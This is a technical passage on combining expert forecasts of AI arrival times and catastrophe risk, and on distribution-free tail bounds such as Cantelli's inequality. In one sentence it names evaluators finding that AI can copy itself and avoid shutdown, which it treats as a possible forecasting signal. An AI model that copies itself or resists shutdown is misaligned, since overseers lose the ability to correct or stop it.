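The median probabilities of several outcomes also may not add up to 100%. Murphy and colleagues avoided this by using averages for their scenario question. However, Adamczewski uses the median for his headline forecast because it gives the same curve whether he combines probabilities or years, though he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

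#### Averaging quantiles

Quantile averaging is a horizontal rule, meaning that it averages the years experts give for the same probability. If A's 10% year is 9 years away and B's is 17, the combined 10% year is 13 years away. The analyst averages the 50% and 90% years the same way. This needs no fitted curve, which is a large part of its appeal.

*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) shows that averaging quantiles makes the combined forecast too narrow. The variance of the quantile average is at most the average of the experts' variances, while the linear pool's variance is that average plus the variance of the experts' means. For A and B, both methods give a mean of 25 years, but the standard deviation is at most 10 years with quantile averaging, compared with 15 for the linear pool.

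This happens because quantile averaging pairs A's early dates with B's early dates, and A's late dates with B's late dates. The distance between the experts therefore moves the centre of the forecast without widening it. If B's mean were 75 years instead of 35, the experts would disagree by 60 years. The linear pool's standard deviation would rise from 15 to 32 years, but the quantile average's would still be at most 10, the same limit as if the experts agreed.

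Cooke also compared the rules on 49 studies in which experts answered questions with known answers. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the accuracy of the quantile average in 28 studies and of the equal-weight linear pool in 2. For open-ended dates, quantile averaging is also as vulnerable to a few enormous answers as the survey's mean years were.

The linear pool can also be too wide. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is underconfident. Suppose two well-calibrated forecasters each have a variance of 100, and their disagreement averages 20 over many questions. The pool adds this disagreement to their variance, for a total of 120. But averaging their central estimates cancels some of their errors, which lowers the average squared error by the same 20, to 80.

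This objection is weaker when the experts are overconfident, because the extra width makes up for some of the uncertainty they left out. In Cooke's data, the test rejected about three-quarters of the individual experts at the 5% level. Krüger also shows that combining quantiles doesn't fully solve the calibration problem, although it can do better than the linear pool in some respects. An office that mainly fears missing an early arrival can sensibly use the linear pool by default, but it should check whether its decision would change under the geometric mean of odds.

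### When the question is a single event

Much of the dispute over combining catastrophe estimates is about whether a spread of probabilities makes a catastrophe less likely. Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that it does, or at least that the usual averages don't show how likely a low-risk world is.

Bates used a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which six things must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. For instance, there must be strong incentives to build such systems, and safe versions must be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. Bates asked 42 people from online forums, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, for the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe once AGI exists. The respondents' direct estimates of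 that probability averaged 23.2%.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each time drawing one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six numbers. Just over half of the results were below 3%, though about 5% were 50% or higher. Low results are common because the product can't exceed the lowest of the six numbers. If one step has a 5% chance, the product is at most 5%, even if every other step is certain. Bates summarized the simulations with a geometric mean of odds of 1.6% and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

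The plain mean of the same simulated risks is about 9.7%, six times the headline figure. For a single yes-or-no event, the plain mean is the right number to act on. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 15.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 6.2%. An insurer who covered many separate events like this one and set premiums as if 6.2% of them would happen would lose money, because about 15.5% of them would happen.

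The law of total variance explains why disagreement adds nothing here. If a catastrophe counts as 1 and no catastrophe as 0, an expert who gives it probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If two experts give 10% and 30%, the average of their variances is 0.15 and the variance of their probabilities is 0.01, for a total of 0.16. If they give 0% and 40% instead, the two parts are 0.12 and 0.04, and the total is again 0.16. The totals match because both pairs have a mean of 20%, and 0.2 × 0.8 is 0.16. Once the office knows the pooled probability of a single event, the spread of the experts' answers gives no further information about how likely the event is. For an arrival time, by contrast, disagreement between A and B widened the pool and could change the chance of early arrival without changing the mean.

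Bates got the 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds across simulated worlds. This is a respectable way to combine people's opinions, but that would be a reason to use it on the respondents' answers to each step. The uncertainty that remains after combining those answers is about which world we are in, and it calls for a plain average.

The simulation also assumes that a respondent's answers on different steps are unrelated. Suppose one person gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Multiplying each person's own answers gives overall risks of 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing their answers at random also produces two combinations of 9%, which lowers the mean to 25%. People who worry about one step may well worry about the others, in which case random mixing understates the average risk. Bates accepts that correlated answers are a serious problem for the method.

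The distribution can still matter for deciding what to investigate. If one expert gives 0% and another gives 40%, research showing which is right could keep the office from taking a useless precaution or give it reason to take a much stronger one. If both give 20%, there is no such disagreement to resolve. Bates similarly recommended that funders spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and that advice doesn't depend on the 1.6%.

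### Two groups that would not converge

Combining forecasts is hardest when the experts differ by a factor of more than a hundred and discussion doesn't bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute studied such a case in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The forecasts are more than three years old, so they are useful for testing pooling rules but not as current estimates.

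The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all specialists in the field, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued with each other online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

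A group concerned about AI risk and a group of sceptics estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

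More evidence might not resolve the disagreement soon either. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

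The groups agreed on much more than a reader would infer from their headline numbers. Both gave roughly a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Much of the disagreement was about timing, which a single probability of an outcome by 2100 can't show.

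If the office treats each group's median as one expert's forecast, the linear pool gives 10.1% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. With two equal groups, the median depends too heavily on a single participant. If everyone had given their group's median, adding one more sceptic would have lowered the median of all participants from about 10% to 0.12%, but the linear pool only to 9.6%.

The 10.1% depends on weighting the groups equally. The institute chose equal numbers from each group to study disagreement, not to represent expert opinion, so the office has to choose its own weights. If it gives the concerned group one-tenth of the weight, the pooled risk is 2.1%. The risk stays above 1% as long as that group gets more than about 4.4% of the weight. An office that would act on a 1% risk therefore only needs to decide whether the concerned group has at least about a 1-in-20 chance of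 being right.

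## Computing the bound from a mean and a standard deviation

The office pooled the forecasts of A and B and got a mean arrival time of 25 years, with a standard deviation of 15 years. It now wants the highest probability of arrival within 5 years that is consistent with this mean and standard deviation. Three closely related inequalities bound tail probabilities, but only one fits this question well.

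### Three inequalities

In the table, *T* is the arrival time, *m* is its mean and *s* is its standard deviation. The letters *c* and *d* each stand for any positive number of years.

| Inequality | Conditions | Event | Upper limit on its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | *T* is never negative and has a finite mean | *T* is *c* or more | *m* / *c* |
| Chebyshev | *T* has a finite mean and standard deviation | *T* is at least *d* away from *m*, on either side | *s*² / *d*² |
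| Cantelli | Same as Chebyshev | *T* is at least *d* away from *m*, on one chosen side | *s*² / (*s*² + *d*²) |

Markov's inequality limits the chance that a quantity is large. If the mean is 25 years, the chance that AI arrives 75 or more years from now is at most 25/75, or one in three. The same reasoning showed earlier that when researchers' mean answer was 18.3%, at most 36.6% of them can have put the risk of catastrophe at 50% or more.

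Markov's limit doesn't restrict the probability of early arrival. A forecaster who gives a 99% chance of arrival in 5 years and a 1% chance of arrival in 2,005 years also has a mean of 25 years. In a set of Berkeley lecture slides, *Concentration Inequalities and Law of Large Numbers*, Tate (2026) calls the limit the best possible for someone who knows only the mean, but "often not good enough".

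Chebyshev's inequality uses the standard deviation as well. The deadline is 20 years before the mean, so the limit is 225/400, or about 56%. However, this limit applies to the combined probability of arrival within 5 years and arrival 45 or more years from now. An office deciding whether to start a safeguard wants to know only the probability of arrival within 5 years.

Cantelli's inequality bounds one tail at a time. For arrival within 5 years, it gives an upper bound of 225/(225 + 400), or 36%. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, credit the two-sided result to Bienaymé in 1853 and Chebyshev in 1867, and the one-sided result to Cantelli in 1928.

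### Deriving the limits

Markov's inequality takes two steps. The mean is the sum of every possible date multiplied by its probability.

1. Drop every date before *c* from the sum. No date is negative, so the sum can't rise.
2. Replace every remaining date with *c*. The sum again can't rise, and it is now *c* times the probability that *T* is *c* or more.

The mean is therefore at least *c* times that probability, and dividing by *c* gives the inequality. Zvavitch (2014) takes the same two steps in *Lecture 6.1, MATH-57091*, using an integral instead of the sum.

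Chebyshev's inequality follows from applying Markov's inequality to the squared distance from the mean, (*T* − *m*)², which is never negative and has mean *s*² by definition. An arrival time is at least *d* years from the mean exactly when the squared distance is at least *d*², so the probability of this is at most *s*²/*d*².

Squaring treats an arrival 20 years before the mean the same as one 20 years after it. Cantelli's inequality avoids this by shifting the quantity before squaring it. Let *Y* = *m* − *T*, the number of years by which AI arrives before the mean date. Its mean is zero and its variance is *s*². The office wants an upper bound on the probability that *Y* is at least *d*.

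1. Add a number *u*, zero or larger, to both sides. *Y* is at least *d* exactly when *Y* + *u* is at least *d* + *u*.
2. Square both sides. Whenever *Y* + *u* is at least *d* + *u*, its square is at least (*d* + *u*)².
3. Find the mean of (*Y* + *u*)². It is *s*² + *u*², because the middle term, 2*uY*, averages zero.
4. Apply Markov's inequality. The probability is at most (*s*² + *u*²) / (*d* + *u*)².

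Every shift *u* gives a valid limit, so the office can choose the *u* that gives the smallest limit. With no shift, the example gives Chebyshev's 56%. A shift of 5 years gives 40%, a shift of 11.25 years gives 36%, and a shift of 20 years gives 39%.

The best shift is always *s*²/*d*, which here is 225/20 = 11.25 years. Substituting it into step 4 and simplifying gives *s*² / (*s*² + *d*²). The web page *Cantelli's inequality* uses this shift and states the result for both the early and the late tail. *Theory Cantelli_Inequality* contains a computer-checkable version of the proof, including the final simplification.

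### The two ends of the range

The 36% limit can't be improved without more information, because one distribution reaches it. It gives a 36% chance of arrival in exactly 5 years, which counts as within 5 years, and a 64% chance of arrival in 36.25 years. Its mean and variance match those of the pool:

mean = 0.36 × 5 + 0.64 × 36.25 = 1.8 + 23.2 = 25

variance = 0.36 × 20² + 0.64 × 11.25² = 144 + 81 = 225

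These dates follow from the derivation. With a shift of 11.25, step 4 amounts to giving each date a score of ((36.25 − *T*)/31.25)² and averaging the scores. Every distribution with this mean and variance has an average score of 0.36. A date within 5 years scores at least 1, and no date scores below 0, so the chance of arrival within 5 years can't exceed 0.36. A distribution reaches that limit only if all its dates within 5 years score exactly 1 and all its later dates score exactly 0, which leaves only the dates 5 years and 36.25 years. Any probability on, say, 25 years adds to the average score without adding to the chance of arrival within 5 years.

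Ion and colleagues use this argument to prove that no other distribution reaches the limit. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) gives the two points for any mean and variance.

The 10-or-40 forecaster, at the other end of the range, has the same mean and standard deviation but assigns zero probability to arrival within 5 years.

Every probability from 0% to 36% is possible, because mixing the two forecasts doesn't change the mean or standard deviation. For example, putting one-quarter of the weight on the worst case and three-quarters on the 10-or-40 forecast gives a 9% chance of arrival within 5 years.

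For any deadline before the mean, the lowest possible probability of arrival by the deadline is zero, because a forecast with the same mean and standard deviation can put all its probability on two dates after the deadline. A mean and a standard deviation can therefore show that early arrival is unlikely, but not that it is likely.

The upper limit falls slowly as the deadline gets closer. Even for arrival today, it is 26.5%, which a forecaster reaches by giving 26.5% to today and the rest to 34 years from now. Reducing the standard deviation makes more difference. With the same mean, a standard deviation of about 6.7 years instead of 15 would lower the five-year limit to 10%.

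If the mean is 25 years and the standard deviation is 15 years, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of arrival 75 or more years away to 225/(225 + 2,500), or 8.3%. Chebyshev's inequality gives a limit of 9%, and Markov's gives 33%. A distribution reaches Cantelli's limit if it puts 8.3% probability on 75 years and the rest on 20.5 years.

An office might worry both that AI will arrive within 5 years, when the safeguard won't be ready, and that it will arrive after 75, when the safeguard may be obsolete. Adding the two limits gives about 44%, but no single forecast can reach both. *Between Chebyshev and Cantelli* (2010) and Ion and colleagues give exact limits for two tails that start at unequal distances from the mean. For this pair, the combined limit is 36%, the same as for the early tail alone. The forecast that puts 36% on 5 years already uses all of the variance, so putting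 any probability beyond 75 years would mean lowering the probability of early arrival.

### Bounding each expert before pooling

The office can get a much lower limit from A and B if it bounds their forecasts separately. A's mean is 15 years with a standard deviation of 5, and B's mean is 35 years with a standard deviation of 15, so the deadline is two standard deviations before the mean in both forecasts. At that distance, Cantelli's limit is always one in five, compared with one in four for Chebyshev's, as Li, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis*.

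So neither expert can give more than a 20% chance of arrival within 5 years, and the linear pool, which averages their probabilities, can't exceed 20% either. The 20% limit also holds for any other rule whose result lies between the two experts' probabilities, including the geometric mean of odds when the office applies it to this one event.

Both 20% and 36% are correct limits, but the second uses only the pooled mean and standard deviation, which don't show which expert was more certain. To produce the 36% worst case, A would have to give 68% to 5 years and 32% to 36.25 years. This has the right mean but a standard deviation of 14.6 years instead of 5. B would have to give 4% and 96% to the same dates, for a standard deviation of 6.1 years instead of 15. The office can rule out both distributions from the experts' separate standard deviations, but not from the pooled figures alone.

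The office can't improve the 20% limit either if it knows only each expert's mean and standard deviation. A could give a probability of 20% to 5 years and 80% to 17.5 years, and B could give 20% to 5 years and 80% to 42.5 years.

| Event | Limit for A | Limit for B | Average of the two limits | Limit from the pooled mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival within 5 years | 20% | 20% | 20% | 36% |
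| Arrival within 10 years | 50% | 26.5% | 38.2% | 50% |
| Arrival in 75 years or more | 0.7% | 12.3% | 6.5% | 8.3% |

Averaging the experts' separate limits never gives a higher limit than pooling their summaries first. Any pair of forecasts that fits the separate summaries also fits the pooled ones, but many distributions fit only the pooled summaries. With 70% of the weight on A, the gap widens slightly. The average of the limits is still 20%, while the pooled mean of 21 years and standard deviation of 13 years give 39.8%. An office that collects its own forecasts should therefore keep each expert's summaries. Readers of a published report that gives only the group's mean and standard deviation can compute only the higher limit.

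### The objection to two-date forecasts

Nobody believes that AI will arrive in either exactly 5 years or exactly 36.25 years. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (Roos, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2020) describes this objection as a standard criticism of such bounds. Only "pathological distributions" reach them, and those distributions rely on the quantity having no upper or lower limit.

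Part of this criticism doesn't apply here. Ruling out arrival dates in the past or after 2100 leaves the 36% unchanged, because both dates in the worst case are in the future and less than 37 years away.

The exact dates also matter less than they seem to. Suppose a forecaster spreads a 30% chance evenly between 1 and 5 years from now, and the other 70% evenly between about 26 and 43 years from now. The mean is 25 years and the standard deviation is 15, as before. This forecast has no spikes, but it still gives a 30% chance of arrival within 5 years. Someone might hold roughly this view if they thought current methods would either succeed soon or fail and leave decades of work to do.

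Groups of forecasters can split similarly. The 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines* gives three forecasters' median times until AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's was 4 years, Ajeya Cotra's was 13 and Ege Erdil's was 40. An equal-weight pool of their forecasts puts the chance within 4 years at one in six or more, because Kokotajlo's forecast has a third of the weight and puts half its probability there. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, reports that some guests on his podcast put AGI 2 years away and others 20. These examples make a two-humped forecast plausible for a group, but they don't show that the gap between the humps is as empty as in the worst case. The three forecasters' own distributions were broad and overlapped a good deal.

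The worst case doesn't have to be believable for the limit to be correct. *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* (2016) describes such a limit as the maximum probability of an event over all distributions with the stated mean and variance. The distribution that reaches this maximum has only a few possible values because there are few constraints. *Constructive approaches to concentration inequalities with independent random variables* (2024) cites a 1958 theorem by Rogosinski that worst cases in such problems are discrete, with a number of points that depends on the number of constraints.

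A planner who rejects the two-date forecast is using a belief about the shape of the distribution. That belief may well be reasonable, but it isn't in the mean or the standard deviation, so the planner has to state it and work out how far it lowers the limit.

The opposite mistake is to treat the bound as a forecast. TU Berlin's *Chebyshev's Inequality* warns students against concluding from a large bound that a distribution has heavy tails. Similarly, a 36% bound isn't evidence that the chance of early arrival is high. The midpoint of the range, 18%, isn't an estimate either, because the mean and standard deviation don't make it more likely than 2% or 30%.

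### Mistakes that produce false bounds

A bound that holds for every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation can still be wrong if either number is wrong or if the analyst takes a shortcut with the formula.

#### Halving Chebyshev's limit

Half of Chebyshev's 56% limit is 28%, which is a valid one-sided limit for symmetrical forecasts. The colleague's forecast described earlier, which is symmetrical, just reaches it. The limit does not hold for lopsided forecasts, such as the worst case, which reaches Cantelli's limit of 36%. TU Berlin's text describes the one-sided limit as tighter than half of Chebyshev's, but this is true only within one standard deviation of the mean, where both limits are above 50%.

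#### The wrong spread

In the earlier example of a hundred experts divided evenly between A's forecast and B's, the standard error of the average central estimate was 1 year. Putting 1 into Cantelli's formula instead of 15 gives a limit of 0.25% for arrival within 5 years, but the experts' summaries allow a chance of 20%, eighty times as high. The false limit would also keep falling as the office surveyed more people, even if none of them became more certain about when AI will arrive.

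The standard deviation of experts' central estimates causes a similar problem. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on a tournament in which forecasters discussed their answers in teams. On one question about the date of advanced AI, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' medians fell by 38% over the tournament, while that of the domain experts' medians rose by 35%. These changes show that the superforecasters came to agree more and the domain experts less, but not whether each person became more certain.

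Suppose A and B discussed their forecasts and both moved their means to 25 years, but kept their own standard deviations of 5 and 15. The standard deviation of their means would be zero, so the bound computed from it would also be zero. Bounding the two forecasts separately gives about 6% for A and 36% for B, so the pooled probability could be as high as 21%.

#### A median in place of the mean

The formula requires the mean, but surveys usually publish medians, and using a median instead can make the limit too low. Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance of arrival 5 years from now and a 70% chance of arrival 25 years from now. The median is 25 years, the mean is 19 and the standard deviation is about 9.2. Using the median as the mean gives a limit of 17% for arrival within 5 years, although the expert put the chance at 30%. With the correct mean, the limit is exactly 30%.

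Most AI forecasts are skewed the other way, with a long tail of late dates and a mean later than the median. Using the median then makes the early limit higher than necessary, which is safe, but makes the late limit too low. The formulas in *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* imply that a median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean. With a standard deviation of 15 years, the two could differ by as much as 15 years, which is a serious error when the deadline is only 20 years before the median.

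#### Means and variances that don't exist

Some distributions have a finite mean but no finite variance. Suppose AI can't arrive in the next 12.5 years, and after that the chance that it still hasn't arrived *t* years from now is (12.5/*t*)². The mean arrival time is 25 years, but the variance is infinite, because very late dates add to it without limit. A simulation wouldn't show this directly, since any finite set of draws has a finite standard deviation. The standard deviation would typically be below 30 years with a thousand draws and above 40 with a million. An analyst who sees it keep climbing as the number of draws grows shouldn't use it in Cantelli's formula.

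Even a finite variance can depend mostly on dates irrelevant to the deadline. In Lifland's forecast for automated coding, moving the last 10% of the probability from 2100 to 2500 greatly raised both the mean and the standard deviation. It also raised Cantelli's upper bound on the chance of arrival within five years from about 63% to about 85%, although Lifland's view of those years hadn't changed. An office that cares only about early arrival can avoid this by counting every date after 2100 as 2100 before computing the mean and standard deviation. This leaves the chance of arrival within five years unchanged and ensures that both summaries are finite.

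The AI Impacts survey didn't collect means or standard deviations. An analyst could compute both from curves like those Adamczewski fitted to the answers and put them into Cantelli's formula, but the result would depend on the choice of curve and so would no longer be distribution-free.

If an expert gives any chance that AI will never arrive, the arrival time has no finite mean. The office can still use the formula by asking for the chance that AI ever arrives, and for a mean and standard deviation that assume it does. Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance of arrival and, assuming AI arrives, a mean of 25 years and a standard deviation of 15 years. The chance of arrival within 5 years is then at most 80% of 36%, or 28.8%. The chance that AI hasn't arrived before year 75 is at most 26.6%, which is the 20% chance of no arrival plus 80% of 8.3%.

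## Tightening the bound with further information

The pooled forecast has a mean of 25 years and a standard deviation of 15, so Cantelli's bound allows a chance of up to 36% that AI arrives within 5 years. An office that finds this limit too high has to state what else it believes about the forecast. Such beliefs lower the limit by anything from a great deal to not at all, and the table shows the effect of several of them.

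| What the office adds | Highest possible chance of arrival within 5 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% |
| AI can't arrive in the past | 36% |
| The forecast has a single peak | 16% |
| The forecast has a single peak, and AI can't arrive in the past | 14.7% |
| The mean absolute deviation is 12 years | 30% |
| The 10% quantile is 10 years | 10% |
| The 10% quantile is 10 years, the single peak comes later than that, and AI can't arrive in the past | 5% |

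### Limits on the possible dates

Ruling out past dates doesn't lower the 36% bound, or the bound for any other deadline between today and the mean, because the worst case always puts all the probability on the deadline itself and one date after the mean.

Excluding past dates can tighten the bound on late arrival. Cantelli's inequality limits the chance that AI takes 30 years or more to 90%, but a forecast that reaches this limit must place the other 10% on a date 20 years ago. If past dates are excluded, the limit falls to 83%, which is the bound from Markov's inequality.

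Knowing a last possible date tightens the bound on the probability of early arrival only if that date is before the later of the two worst-case dates, which is 36.25 years from now. The last possible date can't be much earlier than that, because every forecast with this mean and standard deviation that rules out past dates gives some probability to dates at least 34 years away.

Knowing the skewness doesn't help either. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and is positive when the long tail is on the late side. A gamma curve with the pool's mean and standard deviation has a skewness of 1.2, while the worst case has a skewness of about −0.6. But a forecaster could raise the worst case's skewness to 1.2 by adding a probability of about 6 in a billion that arrival is ten thousand years from now and adjusting the other numbers very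 slightly. The chance of arrival within 5 years would still be almost 36%.

### A single peak

A forecast has a single peak if the probability per year rises up to some date and falls after it. Flat stretches are allowed, and so is a lump of probability on the peak date. The worst case for Cantelli's bound has two lumps with nothing between them, so assuming a single peak rules it out.

Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, derive the limit for this case. For a deadline *d* years before the mean, with standard deviation *s*, the chance of arrival by the deadline is at most

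(4/9) × *s*² / (*s*² + *d*²), if *d*² is at least (5/3) × *s*²

(4/3) × *s*² / (*s*² + *d*²) − 1/3, if *d*² is smaller

The inequality bounds the probability of unusually large values. Reversing the sign of the quantity gives the version for unusually small values, such as early dates. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Arbitrarily Disturbed LTI Systems* (2023) makes the same reversal in work on collision avoidance.

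The five-year deadline just meets the condition for the first line, since *d*² is 400 and (5/3) × *s*² is 375. Its limit is four-ninths of 36%, or 16%. A ten-year deadline falls under the second line, which lowers the limit from 50% to 33%.

The proof follows Cantelli's until the last step. Both use a shift of 11.25 years, which means measuring distances from the date 36.25 years away. In the last step, Cantelli's proof applies Markov's inequality to the squared distance to get an upper limit on the probability. Mercadier and Strobel instead apply a 1980 result by Vysochanskii and Petunin, which cuts that limit to four-ninths of its value when the forecast has a single peak and the distance is large enough. The limit is lower because a forecast with a single peak far in the future can't have a lump of probability at year 5 and none in the following decades.

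*Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* describes the forecast that reaches the limit. In the example, this forecast puts 52% of the probability on the date 36.25 years from now and spreads the other 48% evenly between 10.6 years ago and that date, so about 11% falls before today. Ruling out past dates lowers the limit to 14.7%, although it did not change Cantelli's bound. The new worst case puts 14.7% exactly 5 years from now and spreads the rest evenly from year 5 to about year 52.

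The lower end of the range is still zero. Suppose a forecaster rules out arrival in the next 10 years and then gives AI the same chance of arriving in each later year, if it hasn't arrived already. If the average wait after those 10 years is 15 years, the forecast has a single peak, a mean of 25 years and a standard deviation of 15 years, but no chance of arrival within 5 years.

#### Whether forecasts have one peak

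Mercadier and Strobel wanted to apply the inequality to financial losses, so they tested whether the stock returns of 1,748 firms had a single peak. After they adjusted for changing volatility, a standard test failed to reject a single peak in 96% of cases at the quarterly level, compared with 54% for a normal curve. This doesn't prove that the returns have a single peak, and an office forecasting a first arrival has no such record to test.

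The single-peak assumption must match what the forecaster believes. It is reasonable for someone who expects steady progress and is unsure how much work remains, but wrong for the two-peaked forecast in the previous section, which gave a 30% chance of arrival within 5 years, nearly double the single-peak limit. An office can ask whether the expert thinks arrival is less likely in some period than in both an earlier and a later period of the same length. If so, the forecast has more than one peak.

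A pooled forecast is less likely than one expert's forecast to have a single peak. If A and B both had bell-shaped forecasts, their pool would peak near year 15, dip around year 30 and rise very slightly to a second peak near year 35. Few people would notice the second peak on a chart, but because of it the 16% limit doesn't strictly apply to the pool.

The office can avoid this problem by bounding A and B separately. Cantelli's limit for each was 20%, and if each forecast has a single peak, the limit falls to four-ninths of that, or 8.9%. The pool can't exceed 8.9% either, however many peaks it has. This limit is tighter and needs a weaker assumption, since the experts no longer have to agree closely enough for the pool to have a single peak.

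### The mean absolute deviation

The mean absolute deviation is the average unsquared distance from the mean. Roos and colleagues use it, instead of the standard deviation, along with the mean and the range of possible values.

The mean absolute deviation limits the probability of early arrival. The probability-weighted distances before and after the mean have equal totals, so each side contributes half of the deviation. If the deviation is 12 years, dates before the mean contribute 6. Every date within the five-year deadline is at least 20 years before the mean, so the probability of those dates times 20 can't exceed 6. The chance of early arrival is therefore at most 6/20, or 30%. In general, for a deadline *d* years before the mean, the limit is the mean absolute deviation divided by 2*d*.

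The colleague described at the start, who gave 28.125% to year 5, 43.75% to year 25 and 28.125% to year 45, has a mean absolute deviation of 11.25 years. This gives a limit of 28.125%, which the forecast exactly reaches. The 10-or-40 forecaster has a mean absolute deviation of 15 years, which gives a limit of 37.5%, slightly worse than Cantelli's. With the mean and standard deviation in the example, knowing the mean absolute deviation improves on Cantelli's limit only if it is below 14.4 years.

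The mean absolute deviation is less sensitive than the standard deviation to very late dates because it doesn't square the distances. When the last 10% of Lifland's forecast moves from 2100 to 2500, the limit from the mean absolute deviation on the probability of arrival within five years rises from about 55% to about 72%, while Cantelli's rises from about 63% to about 85%. Both limits rise even though the later dates don't change the forecast's probability of arrival within five years. Few experts could state their mean absolute deviation from memory, so this limit is mainly useful when a simulation can compute the deviation.

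### An early quantile

If an expert's 10% year is 10 years away, the chance of arrival within 5 years is at most 10%. The office doesn't need a mean, a standard deviation or an assumption about the distribution's shape to set this limit. Knowing that the mean is 25 years and the standard deviation is 15 doesn't lower it, because a forecast can put 10% on year 5 and still match both.

The bound is lower if the expert's forecast has a single peak, at a date more than 10 years away. Each year up to the peak is then at least as likely as the year before it, so the first five years hold no more probability than the next five. The chance of arrival within 5 years is therefore at most half of the 10% chance of arrival within 10 years, or 5%.

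The same reasoning applies to published figures, such as the 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. On their own, these figures are consistent with any probability up to 25% by the end of 2031. The bound tightens if we treat them as one person's forecast and assume that the forecast has a single peak.

- If the peak comes after 2039, each year until then is at least as likely as the one before. The first 5 of the 13 years can hold at most 5/13 of the 25%, or 9.6%.
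- If the peak comes before 2039, the probability per year falls from the peak onwards. It averages about 2.3% between 2039 and 2050, so it must be at least that high between the peak and 2039. That uses up so much of the 25% that the chance by the end of 2031 is again below 9.6%.

The limit is therefore 9.6%, or 7.7% after multiplying by the 80% chance that the panel agrees. Spreading the 25% evenly over the years to 2039 earlier gave an estimate of about 10%. That estimate is the maximum if the distribution has a single peak.

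This depends on the second quantile. A forecaster who gave only the 25% year could put the peak in 2028, as Kokotajlo does, and most of the 25% could then fall before the end of 2031. The group's median answers also don't have to behave like one person's forecast. If the panel contains a camp that expects AGI very soon, the office should apply the limit to each expert's answers and then average the results.

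### Computing the limits on a grid

Experts often give combinations of summaries, such as a mean, two quantiles and a belief about the peak, that no published formula covers. In these cases, a computer can find the range of possible tail probabilities with *linear programming*, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.

1. List the possible arrival dates at small intervals, for example every quarter of a year for the next 200 years. Include the deadline. If the forecast allows for it, add a point for "later or never".
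2. Give each date an unknown probability that can't be negative, and require the probabilities to total 100%.
3. Write each summary as a condition on the probabilities. For a mean of 25 years, the dates weighted by their probabilities must add up to 25. For a standard deviation of 15, the squared distances from 25 must average 225. For a 10% year of 10, the probabilities up to year 10 must total 10%.
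4. For a single peak, require the probabilities to rise up to a chosen date and fall after it. Repeat the calculation for every possible peak date and keep the most extreme answers.
5. Find the probabilities that make the chance of arrival by the deadline as high as possible, then those that make it as low as possible.

With a mean of 25 years, a standard deviation of 15 and a grid of whole years, the maximum is 35.99% and the minimum is zero. The exact maximum is 36%, but the worst-case date of 36.25 years isn't on the grid, so the program splits that date's probability between years 36 and 37.

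If no set of probabilities meets all the conditions, the summaries contradict each other. This would happen if an expert gave a mean of 25 years, a standard deviation of 15 and a median of 45, since a median can't be more than one standard deviation from the mean. If a solution exists, the program also produces the forecast that reaches the limit. The office can show this forecast to the expert, and if the expert rejects it, their reason may be usable as another condition.

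According to *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory* (Bertsimas and Popescu, 1999), Chebyshev posed the problem without a proof in 1874, and his student Markov solved it ten years later. In 1960, Isii and Karlin independently connected it to optimization. *Generalized Chebychev Inequalities* (Smith, 1995) brought the method to decision analysis, where an analyst may have only a few quantiles at an early stage. Smith's version bounds the average of any chosen function, so an office could use it to bound the expected cost of being unprepared as well as the chance of early arrival.

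Bertsimas and Popescu also explain why the answer can't be improved without more information. The previous section proved the 36% limit by giving each date a score. Any score works if it is never negative and is at least 1 for dates within the deadline, because its average is then at least the chance of early arrival. If the score is built from the date and its square, the mean and standard deviation determine its average. Finding the score with the lowest average is called the *dual* problem, and under mild conditions that average equals the highest chance of early arrival among all forecasts that fit the summary. An office can therefore check a program's answer by checking one score, without searching through every forecast.

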